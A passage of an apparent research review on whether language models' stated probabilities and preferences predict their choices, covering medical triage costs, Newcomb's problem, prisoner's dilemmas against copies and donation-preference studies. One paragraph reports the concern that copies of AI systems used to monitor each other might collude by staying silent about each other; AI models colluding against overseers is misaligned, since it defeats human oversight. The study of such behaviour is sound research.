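| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models' self-reports of how they weigh mistakes predicted their decisions poorly. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the predictions matched fewer than a third of its decisions, which is worse than picking one of the three options at random. All four models exaggerated how much worse they treated a miss than a false alarm. Asking about a particular patient did not reliably make the reports more accurate. A developer who wants to know how a medical model weighs its mistakes is therefore better off examining its decisions than asking it.

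The fitted costs did much better, but the match rates come from the same cases used to fit the costs, so they are not held-out predictions. Some models also deferred on almost every patient in some tasks. Setting the cost of deferral close to zero easily matches such decisions, so the match tells us little about how the model weighs a miss against a false alarm. Deferral is also ambiguous, because a model is counted as deferring if it answers "no" when asked whether it "can" make a decision. It might answer no because it lacks a blood test, without having compared the cost of waiting with the cost of a mistake.

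Putting a probability in the prompt made the models more decisive, even when that probability was the model's own estimate, and this raised their fitted cost of deferral. If the fitted costs were stable preferences, repeating a model's own estimate back to it should not have changed them.

### Forecasting the effect of a new prompt

Yamin and colleagues then used the fitted costs to predict the effect of changing the prompt. In one experiment, they told the models which costs to use. The fitted costs usually moved toward the target, but some fell short, some overshot, and a minority moved the wrong way.

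To forecast the benefit, they assumed that a model would adopt the stated costs exactly and keep its beliefs unchanged, then calculated how much its total loss would fall. The correlation between the forecast and the actual improvement was 0.56. It rose to 0.91 when they replaced the stated costs with costs fitted to the model's decisions under the new prompt, which suggests that the first forecast was wrong mainly because models adopted the stated costs imperfectly. But the second calculation requires the new decisions, so 0.56 is the better measure of how well the method forecasts.

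In another experiment, the researchers told the models the true probability of illness and assumed that this would change their beliefs but not their costs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was −0.26, so models and tasks with larger predicted gains tended to have slightly smaller actual ones. It rose to 0.75 when the researchers refitted the costs to the new decisions, because being told the probability had also made the models less willing to defer. A forecaster who changes a model's beliefs can't assume that its preferences will stay the same.

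### Tests that found inconsistency

Earlier studies had less favourable results. In February 2026, Yamin and colleagues tested the same four models on the same four tasks against their two conditions for near-rational agents. One condition is that, once the model's stated probability of illness is known, its decision should not help predict who is ill. A model fails if, for example, it states a 30% risk for two groups of patients but diagnoses only the first, and the first group turns out to be ill more often.

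All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, and adjusting the probabilities to match the true rates of illness did not help. The failure was largest for Llama, where adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by about 15%. The reduction was 5% or 6% on average for the other models, and two of those figures are uncertain enough that they could be zero.

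The models did better on the requirement that a higher stated probability should make them more likely to choose diagnosis. Nine combinations clearly met it, six were consistent with choices not changing over part of the probability scale, and one, Llama on fever, violated it.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' stated probabilities were consistent with each other. If half of a group has high blood pressure, and a model puts the risk of heart disease at 40% for that half and 10% for the rest, it should put the group's overall risk at 25%. The models typically departed further from this rule than an ordinary statistical predictor did. Models that passed the tests on decisions did not reliably do well on this one, so stated probabilities can help predict decisions even when they break the rules of probability.

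In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found larger discrepancies. They asked seven models how likely various future events were, then asked them to bet up to $100 at odds from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model that thinks an event is 60% likely should bet that it will happen if the odds imply 25%. No model bet in line with its own estimates more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against theirs in most cases.

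Most of the models bet sensibly on a fair coin, so they could do the arithmetic. Treating the market's odds as evidence would give a model a reason to bet less, but not to bet on the other side, because a belief that moved from 60% towards the market's 25% would still be above 25%. The models mostly chose the same side whether Pal and colleagues told them to maximise money or the logarithm of money, so their bets were not random and followed some pattern that their stated beliefs did not capture.

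The models did somewhat better in two other experiments. When they were less confident of an answer, they were generally more likely to use a search tool and more likely to change the answer if a user challenged it, but both relationships were far from perfect. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar failure. The models in that study often gave useful estimates of their confidence, but they kept answering even when a wrong answer carried a high penalty, and lost much more than they would have by declining to answer when their confidence was low.

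### Why the results differ

Capability explains only part of the difference. Smolin and Wilder gave all nine models the same questions and used the same statistics, so the gap between their weak and strong models must come from the models. Pal and colleagues used older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even among those, better performance on a task went with more consistent action, with an average correlation of 0.51. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models, and GPT-5 matched its fitted costs less often with high reasoning than with minimal.

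The tasks differed too. Smolin and Wilder told the models to reason before every answer and usually gave them a threshold, costs or a payoff to apply. When given one of these, a model needs only a belief and the ability to follow instructions. In the medical tasks, the prompt asked for two short lines and, in its basic form, left the model to decide how bad each mistake was. Match rates were high when the prompt included a probability, which suggests that models apply a rule more consistently when the probability is written out. Similarly, Pal and colleagues found that three small open models became more consistent about which answers they defended when told to state their confidence at the end of an answer.

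Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences between the statistical tests. The February study tested whether the stated probability contained all the information in a decision, and a model can fail that test if even a little is missing. Concordance measures only whether the predictions come in the right order. Suppose a model screens patients only when its stated probability is above 50%, although its instructions imply a threshold of one third. It wrongly refuses to screen every patient between those two figures, but every patient it screens still has a higher probability than every patient it refuses, so its concordance can be perfect.

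Smolin and Wilder did check how much information about the outcome remained once they knew $z$. For highly capable models it was small, below 5% on their scale. But they inferred $z$ from all 16 answers, including the decision they were checking, whereas the February study used only the stated probability, so their $z$ should omit less information. The results of the two studies, both co-authored by Wilder, are compatible because a strong model's stated probability can omit some information and still predict most of its decisions.

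The failure on the Metaculus bets is harder to explain by the choice of test. Pal and colleagues suggest that their methods of measuring confidence may not capture the belief that guides a model's actions, or that the model may have no fixed belief of this kind. Smolin and Wilder's results make the second possibility less likely for the strongest models, at least when the instructions are clear. Running the same bets on those models would show how much of the failure was due to the age of the models tested and how much to the task.

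### Two states and a list of options

Nearly all this evidence comes from questions about the world with two possible answers, such as whether a patient is ill or whether a player is a werewolf. A single probability describes a belief about such a question. If a fever could have five causes, describing a belief about the cause would take four probabilities, and a forecaster would have to know how the model's choice depends on each of them.

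The prompts also listed the options. A doctor who is unsure about a patient might repeat a test, ask about his medicines or tell him to come back in a week. An AI agent running a clinic would have to think of these options itself, and the fitted formulas give no probability to unlisted options. The agent's belief would also change as it received results and reasoned about them, so a probability it stated earlier might not predict its later decisions well.

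## Which decision rule AI systems follow when their choices are predicted

In the clinic, a system's decision to test a patient gives it no evidence about whether the patient is ill. In some other situations, an agent's choice is evidence about something the choice can't affect, such as a prediction someone has already made about it. Two decision rules that always agree in the clinic can recommend opposite choices in these situations, so a forecaster needs to know which rule the agent follows as well as its utilities and beliefs.

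### Newcomb's problem

The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing.

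| | Opaque box is full | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its choice causes, and its choice can't change what is already in the box. If the agent thinks the box is full with probability $q$, one-boxing is worth $1{,}000{,}000q$ dollars and two-boxing is worth $1{,}000{,}000q + 1{,}000$ dollars. Two-boxing is worth 1,000 dollars more whatever $q$ is, so the agent two-boxes however accurate the predictor is.

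Evidential decision theory also counts what an act is evidence for. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, both about agents that one-box and about agents that two-box. The expected values in dollars are then

$$\text{one-boxing: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$

$$\text{two-boxing: } 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

An evidential agent therefore one-boxes. If the predictor's accuracy is $a$, one-boxing has the higher expected value when $1{,}000{,}000a > 1{,}000{,}000(1-a) + 1{,}000$, or $a$ is above 50.05%. This threshold is barely above chance because the million is so much larger than the thousand.

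Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational in Newcomb's problem. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) cites a 2009 survey in which 31.4% of philosophers favoured two-boxing and 21.3% favoured one-boxing. A forecaster needs to know only which rule describes the system she is studying, whichever choice is rational.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

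In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Here are one agent's points:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns an agent one point more than cooperating, whatever the other agent does. Two agents that follow causal decision theory therefore both defect and get 1 point each, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

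Now suppose the other agent is a copy that makes the same choice 99% of the time. A causal agent still defects, because its choice doesn't affect the copy's. An evidential agent cooperates, because it expects 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 points from cooperating and 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.02 from defecting. With these points, it cooperates only if the copy matches its choice more than 75% of the time, a much higher threshold than in Newcomb's problem.

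### Why software agents can face such choices

People rarely meet exact copies of themselves or reliable predictors of their behavior. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that AI systems are more likely to, because others can duplicate or inspect their code and weights. Suppose a company rents servers through an agent that runs on a commercial model. A broker could buy access to the same model, test a hundred draft offers on it, and send the real agent the worst offer that the copy accepted.

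Two companies may also use the same model to negotiate with each other. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) say in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that this is already common, partly because customers choose from the same few highly capable models. The agents' choices can be correlated even if their instructions differ.

Which rule an AI system follows also matters for safety. Some developers hope to use AI systems to monitor each other, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that copies that cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma might also collude against the people overseeing them. If the overseers reward each copy for reporting the other, a causal agent reports its copy, but an evidential agent may stay silent because its silence is evidence that its copy is silent too.

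### Conditioning and intervening

The difference between the rules is easy to see in a causal graph. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition affects both what the predictor expects and what the agent does:

$$\text{predisposition} \to \text{prediction} \to \text{payoff}$$

$$\text{predisposition} \to \text{decision} \to \text{payoff}$$

An evidential agent conditions on its decision, calculating $E[U \mid D=d]$, the expected utility given that its decision $D$ is $d$. If it one-boxes, it probably had a predisposition to one-box, so the predictor probably expected that and filled the box. The decision is evidence about the predisposition that led to it, and therefore about the prediction, which also depends on that predisposition.

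A causal agent calculates $E[U \mid do(D=d)]$ instead. The *do* stands for an intervention that sets the decision to $d$ from outside the graph. This removes the arrow from predisposition to decision, so the decision carries no information about the prediction. The agent's probability that the box is full therefore does not change.

MacDermott and colleagues use the same kind of graph to describe a third rule, functional decision theory. An agent following this rule chooses the policy that it wants every instance of its decision procedure to follow. We can distinguish the rule from evidential decision theory by making both boxes transparent and supposing that the predictor puts the million in the second box only if it expects the agent to take only that box after seeing the money.

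| | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both | Takes one | Takes one |
| Both boxes transparent | Takes both | Takes both | Takes one |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

An evidential agent takes both transparent boxes because it can already see what they hold, so its choice provides no further evidence about the contents. The broker who tests offers on a copy creates a similar situation. When his low offer arrives, causal and evidential agents both accept it if it is better than no deal. A functional agent would refuse low offers as a policy, since the copy would then refuse them too and the broker would have to offer more. A forecaster who has seen a system one-box in the original problem can't tell from that whether it will accept or refuse the low offer.

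### Choices made in sequence

Everitt, Leike and Hutter extend the causal and evidential rules to agents that act more than once. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem may look into the opaque box before it chooses. An evidential agent knows that it would take both boxes after looking, so it prefers not to look. If it initially thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty, and the predictor is 99% accurate, it expects $990,000 from taking only the opaque box without looking, but $501,000 from looking and then taking both. A causal agent doesn't care whether it looks, because it will take both boxes either way.

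In another version, the agent can pay $300,000, before the predictor acts, for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it two-boxes. A causal agent signs, because signing causes the predictor to fill the box. The fine then makes one-boxing the better choice, so the agent one-boxes and ends up with $700,000. An evidential agent expects to one-box without a contract, so it doesn't pay for one. An observer who saw only the last step might conclude that the two agents follow the same rule, because both one-box.

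The evidential rule has two versions when an agent plans ahead, because the agent can treat either its next action or its whole plan as evidence. Everitt and colleagues imagine a parasite that makes its hosts more likely to pet kittens. An evidential agent won't pet a kitten, because petting would be evidence of infection, even though refusing doesn't prevent infection. Now suppose the agent can first give up 4 units of utility to have a doctor remove any parasite. If it treats only its next action as evidence, it values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, so it sees the doctor. If it treats its whole plan as evidence, its intention to refuse any kitten it meets is a sign that it is healthy. It then values skipping the doctor at about −3.5, so it doesn't go.

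### What learning produces

The rule that a learned system appears to follow depends on its training. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studied value-based learners, which estimate the average reward from each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In the study's problems, rewards could depend on both the action an agent took and its policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chose each action.

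In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. If the agent one-boxes with probability $p$, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability $p$. One-boxing then pays $10p$ on average and two-boxing pays $10p + 5$. The average reward of the whole policy is

$$p \times 10p + (1-p)(10p+5) = 5 + 5p$$

| Probability of one-boxing | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | The policy earns |
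|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose the agent begins by choosing at random. It learns that two-boxing gives an average reward 5 higher than one-boxing, so it two-boxes more often. The predictor responds by filling the box less often, which lowers the average reward for both choices but keeps the difference at 5. If the agent keeps learning this way, it ends up always two-boxing and earns 5 per round, when it could have earned 10 by always one-boxing.

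Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the agent takes has the highest expected reward given that it follows that policy. Always one-boxing isn't ratifiable, because an agent with that policy would get 15 on the rare occasions when it took both boxes. The proof assumes that the agent's estimates become accurate and that it eventually chooses the action it estimates to be best nearly all the time. An agent that stopped trying two-boxing early enough could still settle on one-boxing, because it would never learn that two-boxing would give it a higher reward.

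These learners look like causal agents, but a different predictor could make them look evidential. Suppose the predictor predicts each individual action with 99% accuracy, and the agent can't randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee. The agent's past rewards would then average about $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so it would learn to one-box. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reported an early experiment of this kind, in which basic learners chose the action with the highest expected utility in both Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. Anyone forecasting how an AI system will act therefore has to know what the predictor responded to during training, as well as which algorithm the developers used.

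Some learners can't converge on any policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, an agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he expects to find the agent. The agent gets 10 if it avoids him and 0 otherwise. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. But a common type of learner nearly always picks the action that currently looks best and explores only occasionally. Death waits in whichever city this learner mostly chooses, which makes the other city look better, so the learner keeps switching.

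Learners that choose by the logit formula, with a slowly falling temperature, usually settled into stable behaviour in a similar problem. Bell and colleagues also constructed a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning. Their experiments suggest that even these learners never settle in this game and instead swing between the three moves in ever longer cycles, although they have not proved it. We might be able to predict that such an agent will soon change its behaviour, but we can't use its current behaviour to estimate its eventual behaviour.

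Self-driving cars could face this problem in practice. Suppose a developer tests careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days, and finds that careful driving prevents enough accidents to justify the longer journeys. Other drivers don't know which style the cars are using on a given day. Once the cars are common and everyone knows that they always drive carefully, people may cut in front of them more often. Journeys would then take longer than they did in the test, and some of the safety benefit would be lost.

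Bell and colleagues suggest that an agent could avoid these failures by estimating the value of whole policies instead of individual actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements one alternative for small problems, an agent that maximizes its lowest expected reward across a set of possible environments. Neither work covers language model training. Bell and colleagues leave policy gradient methods to future research, and much of what a language model learns about predictors comes from text.

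An AI system's choices can also depend on the decision theory used by whoever rewards it. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers an agent that tries to get the highest score from an overseer, who scores each choice by its expected utility. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the overseer reasons evidentially, doesn't look inside the opaque box, and gives one-boxing the higher score. Even an agent that follows causal decision theory will then one-box, because its choice causes the score. Similarly, a language model might one-box because its graders approved of evidential reasoning during training.

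### What language models answer and how they play

A language model may be able to identify what each rule recommends yet follow neither. In 2024, Oesterheld and co-authors published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems that tests competence and attitude separately. A competence question, such as what evidential decision theory recommends in a given case, has a correct answer. An attitude question asks what the model itself would do. They found that more capable models favoured evidential decision theory more in their attitudes. Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model.

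The reason for the trend isn't clear. Two-boxing was the more popular answer in the 2009 survey, so imitation of philosophers in general doesn't obviously explain it. The models may have learned from writers who favour one-boxing, or may give the answer they expect their developers to like. These answers are also stated preferences, since the payoffs are hypothetical.

Kundu and colleagues tested how models play when they have evidence that another agent resembles them. They gave nine models the prisoner's dilemma with the points in the table above and told them to maximise their own points. The prompt also said how similar the other agent's decision-making was to the model's, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They collected ten answers for each setting, so the exact rates are uncertain.

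When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six models never cooperated at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. These were Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at higher levels, where an evidential agent would have the strongest reason to cooperate. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

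The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated out of self-interest. Another language model sorted this reasoning into 17 categories. By its classification, the models nearly always considered their own points but seldom the total for both players. As the players became more similar, the models reasoned more often that both would reach the same decision.

To describe this behaviour, Kundu and colleagues suppose that if one agent changes its action, the other makes the same change with probability $b$ and otherwise keeps its current action. Suppose both agents are defecting and getting 1 point each. An agent that switches to cooperation expects $2b$ points, so it should switch if $b$ is above 0.5. Setting $b$ to 0 gives the usual game theory assumption that each player decides independently, and setting it to 1 makes the other agent an exact copy.

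This model explains several of the results. When Kundu and colleagues raised the points for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5 by making each cooperator more helpful to the other player, the threshold fell to 20%, and most of the models that responded to similarity began cooperating at much lower levels of similarity. Multiplying all the points by the same number doesn't change the threshold, and it made no real difference to the models' choices. When Gemini reasoned for longer, its switch became sharp at about 50%. However, Kundu and colleagues developed the model partly to capture these results, so the fit is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of results they hadn't used to develop it.

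The threshold also depends on what a model thinks "80% similar" means. In one answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued cooperation at 1.6 and defection at 1.4. Those values are correct if the other agent makes the same choice 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise, which puts the threshold at 75%. Most of the models that calculated an expected value assumed instead that a dissimilar agent would defect, which puts the threshold at 50%. So at 60% similarity, two models that both reason evidentially could choose differently.

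### Whether one model follows one rule

Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned differently in different answers to the same prompt. In another answer at 80% similarity, it argued that defection was better whatever the other agent did, that a similar agent would see this too, and that both would therefore defect. A forecaster could assign a probability to each way of reasoning but couldn't predict the model's choice from a single rule.

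Changes in wording and in the game had large effects on some models. Kundu and colleagues restated similarity as difference, so that 80% similar became 20% different. They also tried a game with three players, each of whom could keep one unit or contribute it to a common pool. The pool grew by half, and the players shared it equally.

| Model | "Different" instead of "similar" | Three players |
|---|---|---|
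| Gemini 3 Flash | Little change | Cooperates at high rates from 60% similarity |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cooperates slightly less | Cooperates at most 42% of the time |
| Gemma 4 31B | Cooperates only at 0% different | Cooperates only at 100% similarity, at most 42% of the time |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Always defects | Always defects |

The three-player result is surprising because the threshold is the same as before. If everyone contributes, each player gets 1.5. A player that keeps its unit, and expects each of the others to follow with probability $b$, gets its own unit plus half a unit from each player who still contributes, or

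$$1 + 0.5 \times 2(1-b) = 2 - b$$

This is less than 1.5 whenever $b$ is above 50%. An agent that applied the same rule to both games would cooperate at the same levels of similarity, as Gemini roughly did. DeepSeek and Gemma did not, so their choices against one opponent poorly predicted their choices against two.

Some models also responded to similarity scores that gave them no information about what the other agent would choose. Kundu and colleagues told the models that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. An evidential agent should ignore such a score, but Gemini and Claude still cooperated when it was high. Of the five models tested, only DeepSeek and Gemma generally treated the score as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated in the original game when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but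 said it was unavailable. The word "similar" seems to encourage cooperation by itself in these models, so calling them evidential agents would lead to wrong predictions.

In a further experiment, the models played each other with similarity scores based on how often they had given the same answers to a set of questions. When the questions were about moral dilemmas, the average payoff was 1.73, where 1 means that everyone defects and 2 that everyone cooperates. When the questions came from a hard academic exam, on which the models' answers often differed, the average was 1.02. But when the models read each other's exam answers and explanations and judged their similarity for themselves, they rated themselves as much more alike, and the payoff rose to 1.62. Two agents might therefore cooperate because they overestimate their similarity, and stop if better information corrects the mistake.

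It is still unclear whether a model's answers to decision-theory puzzles predict its choices in games. Kundu and colleagues used questions about Newcomb-like problems to calculate similarity scores, but did not test whether a model's answers matched its choices. GPT-5.4 mini would be a good model to test first because it defected even when told the other agent was 100% similar to it. If it follows causal decision theory, it should also two-box in Newcomb's problem. If it one-boxed, none of the three rules would fit both choices.

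## Whether measured preferences predict behaviour in other tasks

Researchers have tested whether a model's measured preferences predict its behaviour in other tasks, which they have not done for its answers to Newcomb's problem. They measure preferences with forced choices or questionnaires, then check whether the model shows the same preferences in a different task. The agreement ranges from almost perfect to none, depending largely on what the model has to do in the new task.

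### Advice and refusals

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute began with a task very close to the original measurement. They showed five models from two unnamed developers all 2,556 possible pairs of 72 donation recipients, asked which recipient they preferred in each pair, and turned the choices into a ranking. They also had each model rank 36 of the recipients directly in a single answer. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 for every model, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

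In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models which of two recipients a user should donate to. The ranking implied by this advice correlated with the models' own preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.91. Nobody told the models to follow their own preferences, but the prompt for choosing between two recipients acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to.

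Models often declined to give this advice, so for most of the study the researchers suppressed refusals by starting each answer with a statement of compliance. They then repeated the pairs without that opening and counted the attempts needed to get a usable answer, up to 100. All five models took more attempts for recipients they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three of the models explained 96% to 99% of their refusals to advise on their favourite recipients by saying that the choice was a personal one, compared with 51% to 61% for their least favourite.

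These are correlations, so they don't show that the preference causes the advice. Both could come from a general impression of how worthy each recipient is, which the model picked up from its training text. A forecaster can still use the preference to predict the advice, unless something changes only the advice, such as a company's instruction to recommend only local organisations.

### Working for a preferred outcome

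The same researchers then made the donation depend on the model's accuracy. They told each model that a user in a competition would donate the winnings to a named recipient if the model correctly answered yes-or-no questions about passages of text. Two models were more accurate when the money would go to recipients they preferred, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. A third tended to be less accurate for recipients it preferred, and two showed no reliable relationship.

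That model's accuracy rose fairly steadily with its preference for the recipient (a correlation of 0.64), but the rise was tiny. It answered 88.9% of questions correctly for the recipients it ranked lowest and 89.5% for those it ranked highest, a difference of about 64 questions out of 9,427. It also refused more often to answer on behalf of recipients it ranked low. It sometimes objected that helping would be cheating, and did so more often for low-ranked recipients, so the reason it gave could hide the preference.

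Slama and colleagues found no reliable effect on longer tasks, which required the models to search the web, run code or solve hacking challenges. But they tested only ten recipients per model on these tasks, with five runs for each task and recipient, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one on the reading questions.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, designed a larger test of effort. They used the forced-choice method from *Utility Engineering* to fit utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved from a given religion, nationality or animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome. Within each religion, nationality or species, they also rose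 almost perfectly with the number of lives saved.

The researchers then told each model that it was competing against other writers and that, if its work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The outcome came from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's ranking, and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. The models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese. Three other language models compared each pair of texts without knowing what the sponsor had promised. A majority agreed on a winner in 3,865 of the 8,400 pairs, and the percentages below leave out the ties.

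| Prompt for one text | Prompt for the other text | How often the first text won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Plea for maximum effort | Same prompt without the plea | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "You are world-class" at the task | "You are skilled" at the task | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |
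| Outcome the model ranks high | Treatment at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7% to 51.4% |

Offering a model an outcome it preferred made no detectable difference. None of the 28 combinations of model and writing task showed a reliable improvement, whereas the plea for effort improved 25 of them. Even a win rate of 53.6%, the top of the interval, would mean fewer than four extra wins per hundred untied comparisons, compared with about 27 for the plea.

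The other rows rule out several simple explanations for this result. The judges could recognise better writing, since they so often preferred the work written with the plea. The plea also made essays about 17 words longer and failure reports about 66 words longer, while the preferred outcomes added 0.3 and 1.6 words. The models could have written better, because a preferred outcome did no better than the children's hospital prompt, and adding a plea to that prompt improved the work. The models also took some account of what the prompt said about the sponsor, since harmful outcomes made their writing worse even after the researchers removed the refusals.

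The win rate did not rise reliably as the difference in utility grew, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 people did not improve the writing compared with a contest that had no stated outcome. These results are evidence against the explanation that the preferred outcomes were not attractive enough. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either.

### Whether the promise was a real incentive

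A model might want the outcome and still not believe the promise. Let $c$ be the probability it assigns to the sponsor keeping the promise, and let $g$ be how much extra effort would raise its chance of winning. The expected benefit of extra effort is then

$$c \times g \times \big[u(\text{outcome}) - u(\text{nothing})\big]$$

If the model thinks the promise has a 1% chance of being true, and extra effort would raise its chance of winning by 10 percentage points, the expected benefit of that effort is only a thousandth of the difference in utility. In a forced choice, the model only compares two outcomes, so these probabilities don't shrink the difference. The fitted utilities could therefore describe real preferences and still fail to predict effort in the contest.

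Disbelief can't be the whole explanation. Even a thousandth of the difference would be enough to motivate an expected utility maximiser that had no reason to avoid effort. We also have to assume either that the model prefers to avoid effort or that it writes to a habitual standard unless someone asks for more. The second assumption fits the plea's success well, but if it is true, a forecaster should not treat the model's writing as the work of a utility maximiser.

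The results for harmful outcomes only partly answer the objection. They show that a sponsor's promise can change how a model writes, but a model trained to avoid harmful projects may react to the mention of one without believing the sponsor exists. Zhou and Ackerman also chose the harmful outcomes separately, without fitting utilities to them, so we can't tell whether quality falls as utility falls or only when a prompt triggers that training. The prompts also told the models to focus solely on the essay or other work, which may have led them to ignore the sponsor's promise.

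An experiment could avoid the problem by using a consequence that the researchers can deliver. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, models had to start the task they chose, so there was no promise to doubt. Researchers could truthfully tell a model that the quality of its essay determines which of two tasks it gets next. They would also have to let the model see the rule applied often enough to believe it.

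Zhou and Ackerman conclude that alarming preferences found with forced choices are not necessarily a safety concern, because they do not motivate models the way desires motivate animals. This seems too reassuring, because a model that ranks some nationalities above others may write equally good essays whichever nationality's lives are at stake, but the donation results suggest that it could still recommend spending money on the nationalities it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman acknowledge that preferences could affect behaviour in settings they did not test, and that they left out the most advanced models because of the cost.

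### Why advice follows preference more closely than effort does

Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may push them to work well whoever benefits, and that this pressure may be stronger on complex tasks. If so, preferences might have more influence on a model trained less strongly to be helpful, or when it isn't clear what would be helpful. They also suggest that the preferences are associations learned from text, which are enough to produce a consistent ranking but not to make the model pursue anything.

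Both suggestions fit the results, but the tasks also differ in a simpler way. A model that recommends one of two recipients is answering almost the same question as before, so whatever process produced the preference can also produce the advice. The question about the passage has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the recipient. For the preference to affect accuracy, the model would have to connect the donation with its own performance, then read more carefully or deliberately answer wrongly. The researchers also kept reasoning to a minimum, which gave the model little opportunity to make that connection.

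A forecaster could test these explanations by giving a model a task with no correct answer and no obvious way to be more helpful, such as writing a neutral description of each recipient. Warmer descriptions of preferred recipients would suggest that preferences can affect open-ended writing when nothing in the task counteracts them, but would not show that the model was trying to benefit anyone.

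### Letting models decline to choose

Some of the disagreement between measured preferences and later choices may come from the measurement. A forced choice records a strong preference and an arbitrary guess in the same way. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied this by giving 24 models the option not to choose. They ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by having the models compare them two at a time, and ranked them again from what the models chose to do in 3,000 dilemmas where such values conflict. They call these choices revealed preferences, although the dilemmas were hypothetical.

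When the models had to pick a side in both parts, the correlation between the two rankings varied greatly between models. It was about 0.2 for the largest version of Llama 3.1. The researchers then let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing the values in the abstract, and left those answers out of the ranking. Llama's correlation rose to about 0.7, and the correlations for most of the other models also rose. Forcing a choice where a model had no clear preference had apparently added noise to the ranking.

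When the researchers allowed neutral answers to the dilemmas as well, the correlations fell to around zero or below for many models. This does not mean that the models acted against their values, because some of them answered neutrally nearly every time. A model that did so in 98% of the dilemmas would leave only 60 choices from which to rank 16 values. Among 16 models with a capability score, the more capable ones had better agreement when neutral answers were available only in the abstract comparisons (a correlation of 0.58), but not under either of the other two methods.

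The neutral "depends" answers may reflect the preferential gaps that Thornley describes, but the model may instead need more information about the situation, or its developers may have trained it to avoid taking sides. Mahajan and colleagues did not test for such gaps by slightly improving one option.

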